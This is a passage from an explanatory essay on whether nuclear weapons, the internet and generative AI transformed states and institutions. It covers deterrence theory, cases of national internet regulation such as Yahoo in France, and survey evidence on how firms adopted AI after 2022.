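Herz's original argument has at least two gaps. First, people can only transfer their loyalty to a better protector if one exists. A lord whose castle could not withstand cannon might turn to a king with a larger army, but in 1957 no organisation of any size could stop a nuclear attack. Second, the ability to destroy a country is different from the ability to rule it. The army that besieged Siena starved the city into surrender, and Florence then governed it. A nuclear missile destroys the people and property that a conqueror would want to tax. Weber defined a state by its monopoly of legitimate force within its territory, and another country's nuclear weapons do not end that monopoly unless someone fires them.

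### How deterrence replaced defence

The strategist Bernard Brodie had proposed a different answer in 1946. He wrote that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, and that from then on their main purpose would be to avert them. A state that could not stop an attack could still make sure the attacker suffered just as badly.

Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, which is enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 200 missiles in silos and its enemy fires two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 32 missiles survive. In 1959 the British prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would put an end to the United Kingdom, so 32 would deter almost anyone. But if better guidance raises the chance to 95 percent, the expected number of surviving missiles falls to 0.5. Countries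 therefore put missiles on submarines and trucks, which an enemy has to find before it can attack them.

Nuclear deterrence can protect places that no army could hold. West Berlin lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger Soviet-bloc forces. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Gavin argues that only the American threat to use nuclear weapons made the city defensible. He describes a memo the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the 1961 crisis. Schelling advised choosing nuclear targets for their psychological effect on Soviet leaders and treating any military damage as incidental. He reasoned that a strike would persuade them to back down by showing that the war might get out of control. Gavin doubts that it would have ended there, since Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of a general war and launched their entire arsenal.

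The danger of losing control also helps keep the peace. Neither side would bring on its own destruction over a minor defeat, so if leaders could be certain that a war would stay small, they might be more willing to start one. This is the stability-instability paradox, and Eisenhower's advisers were discussing a version of it by 1958. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, argues that fear of unintended escalation is what discourages these smaller wars. Deterrence would be weaker without any risk of accidents, though too much risk would be disastrous.

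### How far states changed their behaviour

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that mutual second-strike capability should transform international politics. If neither side can win, military superiority loses most of its value. Jervis expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that depended little on who had more weapons.

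The best evidence for his view is that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that great powers have not fought a major war with each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, add that the United States made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba even though it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. To end the Cuban crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The superpowers then avoided direct showdowns for the rest of the Cold War.

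In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press accept that nuclear weapons have helped prevent great-power war, but find that states still race for better weapons and compete for allies and strategic territory. In a 2021 summary for the University of Virginia's *Statecraft Series*, they argue that this competition is sensible because deterrence is difficult. An arsenal that can survive an attack is hard to build, and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to get one. Such an arsenal can become vulnerable again as sensors and guidance improve. A country that relies on nuclear threats to deter a conventional invasion also needs more than the ability to destroy its enemy's cities, because the enemy may not believe that the country would bring about its own destruction to avoid defeat.

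American policy gives them a good deal of support. In the arms talks of the 1970s, American negotiators tried to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while keeping their own advantage in quality, according to research by Brendan Green discussed in *Just Like Yesterday*. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had kept both superpowers vulnerable by restricting missile defences.

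Lieber and Press also point out that countries have attacked nuclear powers. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Craig and Amadae reply that these attackers had no nuclear weapons, while Jervis's theory concerns wars between states that do. India and Pakistan are a harder case for Jervis. They fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. Both conflicts stayed far below full-scale war, but Jervis's theory predicts that such crises will be rare.

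Craig and Amadae also reply that long-standing policies are not always rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and then reversed the policy. They argue that military planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but political leaders backed away when one seemed possible. Jervis similarly thought that officials were applying ideas from before the nuclear age. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because caution then counts as evidence for the theory, while competition counts as evidence that leaders have misunderstood their situation.

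Lieber and Press have the stronger case on everyday competition, since arms races and the search for missile defences went on for decades. Jervis has the stronger case on major war, although trade, alliances and changing norms could also have reduced wars. *Just Like Yesterday* reports that statistical studies which control for such factors have mixed results.

### The institutions that did change

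The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It is much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. The IAEA does not own the plants it inspects, and if it finds a violation, it reports it to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have their vetoes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failure of Baruch's proposal for lessons about other technologies, including AI.

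Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Gavin sees self-interest in American support for the treaty, because a small country with a bomb can deter the United States as well as its neighbours.

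In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

Governments also changed who decides to go to war. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express approval. A US president can now order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or anyone else, partly because a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour. The Constitution still gives Congress the power to declare war. Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift, since the rule has stayed the same while circumstances have changed its effect.

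Arms control treaties have been less durable. The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, partly because of successive agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026 and left no binding limit on the two largest arsenals.

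Most of this change was evolutionary by the definitions used here. States adjusted their armies, treaties and chains of command but remained the political unit. Nuclear weapons did not guarantee the survival of any particular state, though. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of them when it broke up into fifteen states in 1991.

### What survival so far is worth as evidence

The world has gone 77 years since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war, but that record is only modestly reassuring. Suppose someone initially thinks that the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. If it is 1 percent, the chance of 77 peaceful years is 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the chance is about 93 percent. The peaceful record should therefore raise this person's confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to 67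 percent (93 divided by the sum of 93 and 46). That is a small change, given that the higher figure implies a 63 percent chance of war over the next hundred years and the lower one about 10 percent.

The record may be even weaker evidence because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted. People elsewhere survived to write about Siena's loss of independence, so historians can compare the cities that fell with those that did not. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who checks the record will therefore find no such war, whether the risk was high or low, so the record is not evidence for either figure over the other and the person in the example should stay at 50 percent. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this effect leads people to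 underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

Some philosophers doubt that the effect is so strong. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. On this reasoning, survival is evidence of lower risk and the 67 percent figure stands. The bias would also be smaller if a nuclear war left many survivors, since some historians could then record the failure. Einstein guessed in 1945 that such a war could kill two-thirds of humanity and leave enough people and books to rebuild civilisation. But even without any bias, 77 years of survival cannot rule out a yearly risk of 1 percent.

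Near misses add useful evidence because they leave witnesses. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from an exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. It is hard to estimate a yearly probability of nuclear war from such incidents, because Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him and governments may have kept other alarms secret.

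## The internet and the forecast that borders would stop mattering

The people who predicted in 1945 that states would end thought governments could no longer protect their territory. Fifty years later, other forecasters thought governments would soon be unable to enforce their laws within their territory, because anyone with a computer could reach a foreign website as easily as a local one.

### The case against territorial law

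The American lawyers Johnson and Post (1996) made the most careful version of this forecast in *Law and Borders*. They argued that law normally follows borders for four reasons. Governments have power inside their own territory, people nearby feel most of the effects of an action, those people's consent makes the rules legitimate, and travellers who cross a border know that different rules apply. They thought the internet undermined all four. Too many messages crossed borders for any customs service to check. A website in Belgium affected Brazilians as much as one in Brazil did. No country had a better claim than another to make rules for a discussion group with members everywhere, and users seldom knew which country a website was in.

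Johnson and Post also expected claims of jurisdiction to conflict. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites because Minnesotans could visit them. By the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would have to obey every country's laws. Johnson and Post proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a separate place where users and system operators make the rules, and that governments defer to those rules unless their vital interests were at stake. They thought filtering at national borders would probably fail, at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade.

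John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, went further in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), telling governments that they had no moral right to rule online and no means of enforcement that anyone there had reason to fear. He was reacting to a new American telecommunications law that, he complained in his covering email, set a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. But he claimed independence only for people's "virtual selves" and accepted that governments would go on ruling their bodies, a concession that turned out to matter a great deal.

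*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg, extended the forecast to tax. They argued that gunpowder had favoured large states and that microprocessors would favour individuals. They predicted that rich people would move their money and business into encrypted networks, and that governments would have to compete for them or lose the revenue.

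In *Against Cyberanarchy*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith separated the claim that states could not regulate the internet from the claim that they should not. Later events are evidence mainly about whether states could regulate it.

### The French case against Yahoo

In early 2000 the American company Yahoo hosted auctions of Nazi memorabilia on servers in California. Article R645-1 of the French Criminal Code prohibits exhibiting Nazi insignia in public, according to a summary by the UN crime office, UNODC. LICRA, a French anti-racism group, gave Yahoo eight days to stop the auctions in a letter dated 5 April, but sued in Paris after five days, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), an American appeal ruling.

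On 22 May the French judge ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo replied that its service was aimed at Americans, that the US Constitution protected it, and that no technology would let it comply fully. The judge asked three experts whether the claim about technology was true.

*Interim Court Order* (County Court of Paris, 2000) reproduces the experts' reasoning. About 79 percent of connections through members of the French access providers' association used addresses recognisable as French, and those members served 87 percent of home users. Multiplying the two gives 69 percent, and the experts estimated 70 percent. Two of them thought Yahoo could filter almost 90 percent by also asking the remaining visitors for their nationality, a figure that assumes about two in three would answer honestly. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols,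 objected that people could lie and that Yahoo would have to question users all over the world because of one French order.

Yahoo's own business practices counted against it. It showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it was already locating them. It could check delivery addresses, and it already refused to auction human organs, cigarettes and live animals. On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day it was late.

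In early 2001 Yahoo banned the sale of items that glorify hate groups worldwide, and said it did so for its own reasons. *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) treats the change as a surrender to the French court. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) summarises their account as saying that Yahoo faced the seizure of its assets in France. The timing makes their explanation likely, but the court had imposed no penalty by 2006, and Yahoo had not fully complied. An American judge found that it still offered *Mein Kampf* and stamps with swastikas.

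Yahoo had meanwhile asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable. It won in the district court on free-speech grounds, but in 2006 the appeals court dismissed the suit by six judges to five, and the six disagreed about the reason. France had changed what Yahoo sold without any help from American courts.

In a *Financial Times* column on the French decision, Goldsmith argued that border controls can work without being perfect. He also thought that filtering meant internet companies would not have to follow the strictest national law everywhere. The outcome supports his first argument better than his second, since Americans could no longer buy these items on Yahoo either. Johnson and Post were wrong that France was powerless, but they were right that one country's rules would affect people in others.

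### Acting on companies within reach

Yahoo had a French subsidiary, but even when a foreign company has nothing in a country, the government can act on the businesses that connect it to customers. Someone who wants to gamble on a foreign website has to find it, connect to it, perhaps install an app, and pay. Search engines, internet providers, app stores and banks handle these steps, and most of them have offices, licences or customers in the country that they do not want to lose. A million gamblers might use two thousand websites but only a few dozen banks, so officials who regulate the banks have far fewer parties to watch.

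Search engines can make material hard to find without deleting it. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to remove some outdated or irrelevant results from searches for people's names. In 2019 the court held that EU law did not require Google to do this worldwide. By then companies could locate users well enough to give Europeans different results from everyone else.

Courts can order internet providers to block a site. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when British providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, in 2012, users mostly went elsewhere. When providers blocked 19 such sites the next year, some users switched to paid services. People could still get around the blocks, but many no longer found it worth the trouble.

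Payment firms can cut off a site's income. In October 2006 the United States barred them from handling payments for most online bets, and PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, stopped taking American players' money the same month.

App stores are convenient for governments because Apple and Google control most of what people install on their phones. In January 2025 both companies removed TikTok in the United States, where a new law exposed them to fines of up to $5,000 per user. They had also removed a voting guide by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny during Russia's 2021 election, after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their local employees.

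Companies sometimes withdraw their staff to escape this kind of pressure. The social network X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its representative. The judge then ordered internet providers to block X and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. X came back online in Brazil in October after paying its fines, blocking the accounts the judge objected to and naming a new representative.

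HavenCo was an attempt to operate without a host country. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how American entrepreneurs set up servers in 2000 on a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast, whose occupant had declared it a sovereign principality. They hoped to put unpopular speech beyond the reach of any other government. Kerr reports Goldsmith and Wu's explanation that HavenCo failed partly because other companies would not cooperate with businesses based there.

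Governments have used the same method on mobile wealth. A 2010 American law imposed a 30 percent tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and more than a hundred governments now exchange bank data. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that this had cut offshore tax evasion by individuals to about a third of its former level, although multinational companies still moved about $1 trillion of profits to tax havens in 2022. Taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged about 33 percent of GDP in 2000 and 34 percent in 2024. Most of this revenue never depended on the very rich, because employers withhold income tax from wages and shops collect sales tax.

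### China's filter

China's government built the kind of filter that Johnson and Post expected to fail. Chinese networks block listed foreign addresses and domain names at the border, and can cut connections that contain banned terms. Domestic companies have to screen what their users post, and the police sometimes arrest users for their posts. China had about 100 million internet users when Goldsmith and Wu were writing and more than 1.1 billion by 2025. Filtering did not prevent China from becoming the world's largest exporter of goods in 2009.

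Kerr thought this system needed much higher compliance than copyright law does, because it would fail if millions of people got around it. An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) suggests that censors can tolerate more evasion than Kerr thought. They gave students in Beijing free tools for bypassing the filter and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read it, those students kept reading it afterward and changed their political views. The filter therefore worked partly because people did not look for such news, which might change quickly in a crisis.

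### Large and small markets

The EU influences foreign companies mainly through the size of its market. Its General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The Irish regulator supervises many American and Chinese companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China.

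A small country could copy the regulation word for word and not get the same effect. Suppose a rule costs a company $50 million a year to follow. The company will comply in a country where it makes $2 billion in profit, but will leave one where it makes $20 million. Geist (2002) warned that the United States and the EU would make most internet policy and that countries such as Canada would have little room for their own. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead. Canada has also given in to pressure from another state. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

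### Shutdowns and age limits

Some governments now switch the internet off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The Taliban cut off almost all of Afghanistan for about two days in the autumn of 2025, and Iran's government shut down the country's internet during mass protests in January 2026. A shutdown needs little technology, since a few access providers usually carry most of a country's traffic, but it stops banks and businesses from working.

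Democracies have mostly chosen narrower restrictions. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for the companies and none for children or parents. The regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children stayed off, since some had several accounts and others could open new ones.

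Britain has required age checks for online pornography since July 2025. Within days, apps that disguise a user's location were among the most downloaded in the country, as Johnson and Post would have predicted. In October the regulator fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide information. 4chan, which had less to lose in Britain than Yahoo had in France, refused to pay. Its lawyers say it has no operations in Britain, and it had already sued the regulator in the United States.

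In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with it. Young people already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 of them on 8 September. The government lifted the ban that night, but the reaction still forced the prime minister to resign the next day.

### What governments still fail to enforce

Goldsmith and Wu concluded that physical coercion by governments still mattered far more than people had expected. Kerr agreed that they had refuted the forecast in its pure form, but thought they had chosen favourable cases. He listed nine others that would support the opposite conclusion. The United States charged only 94 people under its main computer-crime law in 2004, although every connected computer was under frequent attack. The man who released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000 caused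 billions of dollars in damage but never faced charges, because the country had no law against it. About two-thirds of all email was spam.

Kerr suggested that enforcement depends on whom a law regulates, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead technically at the time, and how much money and political support enforcement takes. A law will usually work if it needs only modest compliance from large companies, but usually won't if it needs near-perfect compliance from determined criminals, especially if they live under a government that tolerates them.

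File-sharing illustrates the difference. Record companies could sue Napster out of business because it ran a central directory. No company runs BitTorrent, a method of sharing files directly between users. In Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, Barlow cited BitTorrent's survival as evidence that he had been broadly right. But his example applies only to activities that don't need a central company, and most people have chosen services that rely on one.

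### Private rules for public debate

The companies that governments use as intermediaries also make their own rules. Johnson and Post had hoped that users and system operators would govern online spaces together, but a few companies now decide what billions of people may post and what they are likely to see. In January 2021 Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump while he was president. No American official could lawfully have silenced him in that way, which helps explain the appeal of the political scientist Ian Bremmer's claim that technology companies now rival states.

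But much of this power rests on a statute. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in the law that Barlow attacked, but left in place Section 230, a clause that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the sites take down. Congress could repeal it. Other governments already impose more duties on platforms, and in December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million under its platform law. The US government called such rules censorship and barred from the country a former European commissioner who had championed them. Goldsmith and Wu had predicted that struggles between governments with different ideas about the internet would shape its future.

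## AI in firms, professions and public offices since 2022

The forecasts about the internet took a decade or more to test. Researchers began measuring the use of generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They now have almost four years of figures, enough to check parts of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

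Narayanan and Kapoor's term "normal technology" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call this the median outcome and do not assign it a probability.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation, their term for product development, turns a method into a product people can use. In the adoption stage, a person, team or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion may then require firms to reorganise and norms and laws to change.

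Invention in AI has been fast, though computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas could slow it. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would change society slowly even if nothing slowed invention.

Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better cars could drive on more roads and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because driving errors can kill people. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in every industry or even every firm. Exam results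 can therefore be misleading. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to grade, such as preparing filings.

At the adoption stage, people have to change their habits and learn what a tool does badly. Diffusion is the least predictable stage, because it can depend on many parties agreeing to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control in a 2025 guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The system still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

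They expect the change to take decades because its stages form a loop. Developers learn from users what to fix, users then find new uses, and each round takes time. With earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electric power, which factories took forty years to exploit, these rounds added up to several decades. They also doubt that AI could take over most of the economy all at once, because when machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do.

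The guide describes the core of this thesis, that a technology has to be used before it has most of its effects, as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. The forecast that those effects will take decades is the part that evidence could refute.

### The evidence from predictive tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence of slow AI adoption comes from high-stakes decisions. They had earlier listed about 50 tools that predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used regression, a statistical method many decades old, with a few hand-picked factors. None used the methods behind modern language models.

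They attribute the delay largely to safety. The American hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One input was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in the test records the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

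Courts may also keep old methods simply because they lose little by doing so if the new ones predict no better. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than a formula using only age and number of previous convictions. The list of 50 tools is therefore weak evidence about how fast courts and hospitals would adopt something that clearly worked better.

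### Users who do not wait for their institutions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Alexander's deeper disagreement with the two is about AI that improves itself, but he also disputes their account of adoption.

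Scott Alexander argues that "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing, which Alexander says he and many of his colleagues do regularly. Because a chatbot works in ordinary language and can help with many tasks, people can consult it as they would an assistant, and they often do so against company policy.

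He cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 percent of programmers used AI to write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. He also doubts that hours of use are the right measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys mix trivial and serious uses. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but the count included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Alexander's figure of 76 percent also dates from about 2024, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded and which doctors were surveyed. A fourfold rise among lawyers in a single year also looks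 too large to reflect a change in behaviour alone. Such surveys are more useful when they ask how often people use AI and what for.

Whether generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies may depend on whether one counts users or hours of use. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model. But most people used AI so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which amounts to assuming that people got a quarter more done in each hour they used it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing, so AI may have spread more slowly than computers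 when measured by hours of use.

They also object to a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. The objection is sound, because a social network is of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users a year later, suggesting that growth had faded once curious people had tried it. But growth then sped up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

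Another of their examples is evidence of both slow and rapid adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day, although they were better and one click away. Then GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users had learned nothing new, so in this case a better product removed the barrier in days.

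### What firms report

The best data on firms come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It covers 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000, so that each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026) analyses answers to extra questions about AI that the bureau added from November 2025 to January 2026, and finds that 18 percent of firms had used AI in at least one business function.

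The share of firms using AI was higher when weighted by employment, at 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. The weighted share is the proportion of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, and many of those workers may never use it themselves. For example, if nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use it but the weighted share is 55 percent. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

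Most firms that used AI used it narrowly, with 57 percent applying it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it to help workers with their tasks, and only 2 percent had cut jobs because of it.

Bonney and colleagues separately asked firms whether individual workers used AI, and 23 percent said yes. Only 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, so workers in at least 5 percent of firms must have been using it without formal adoption. The real number is probably higher, because some firms that had adopted AI reported no use by workers, and managers do not always know what their staff do. This supports Alexander's claim that individuals go around their institutions. But these workers also used AI narrowly, mainly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up, and 65 percent of the firms where workers used AI reported three tasks or fewer.

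Firms' use of AI has continued to rise. When the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped. Nobody can tell exactly how much of the jump came from the new wording, because the bureau never asked the two questions side by side. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

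Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share on the new question rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent about eleven months later. Health care, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow, rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent and was above the average throughout. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys at a time, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Firms with one to four employees, at 23.3 percent, were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen, perhaps because an owner with two employees can start using AI without asking anyone.

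The newest reading is harder to interpret because the bureau changed its question again after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering yes fell to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. The new name may have confused some respondents, but nobody has established that.

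If the share of firms using AI continued to rise at the pace of the past year, it would reach half around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD projects a similar rise across its member countries, from 20 percent of all firms in 2025 to about 45 percent by the end of the decade, and from 52 percent of large firms to more than 80 percent, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of American factory power, but that share was measured in horsepower, which reflects how much of the work motors did. The Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI even if it used it only once in two weeks to write an advertisement. A fair comparison would need a measure of how much of a firm's work AI does.

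Other surveys find far more users but similarly light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had been through its training programme for small businesses and were probably keener on new tools than most. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86 percent of those surveyed used AI, up from 56 percent in 2024, but only 18 percent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune, 2026) adds that 63 percent of the users used AI daily, while only 18 percent used agents,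 which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

### Effects on jobs and output

So far, few firms report large effects. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, whereas employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment. Tabarrok reports that 94.6 percent answered "no change" in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7 percent did so two years later, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

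These averages may hide a difference between light and heavy users. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into more business functions or invested in it, but not in firms where only individual workers used it. Firms with broader use also performed better. AI may not have caused either pattern, since a shrinking firm may turn to AI to save money and a successful one can afford to experiment. But if deeper use does reduce jobs, the reassuring answers of 2026 mostly describe firms that do not yet use AI extensively.

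Software is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early. Alexander reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI already wrote 30 percent of the company's code. But Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and appeared modest, even though AI excelled at self-contained coding problems. Both statements date from 2025, and coding tools have improved since.

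One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a team spends 20 days on a release, 7 of them writing code and 13 deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI halves the writing time, the release takes 16.5 days and the team can produce 21 percent more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be only 54 percent. The gain could be smaller if there is more code to review but no additional reviewers. To gain more, the team would have to change how it reviews and tests, which is a decision for the organisation.

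The same arithmetic helps explain why so many people can use AI while their organisations hardly change. In an office that decides benefit claims, for example, a caseworker who drafts letters with a chatbot may need 10 minutes for each instead of 30, and can start immediately without permission. But if each letter then waits nine days for a supervisor's signature, claimants notice no difference. Shortening the wait means changing who may sign, which could require a new regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already sped up much of what was easy. They add that in fields such as law, the gains can also cancel out because both sides use AI to produce more.

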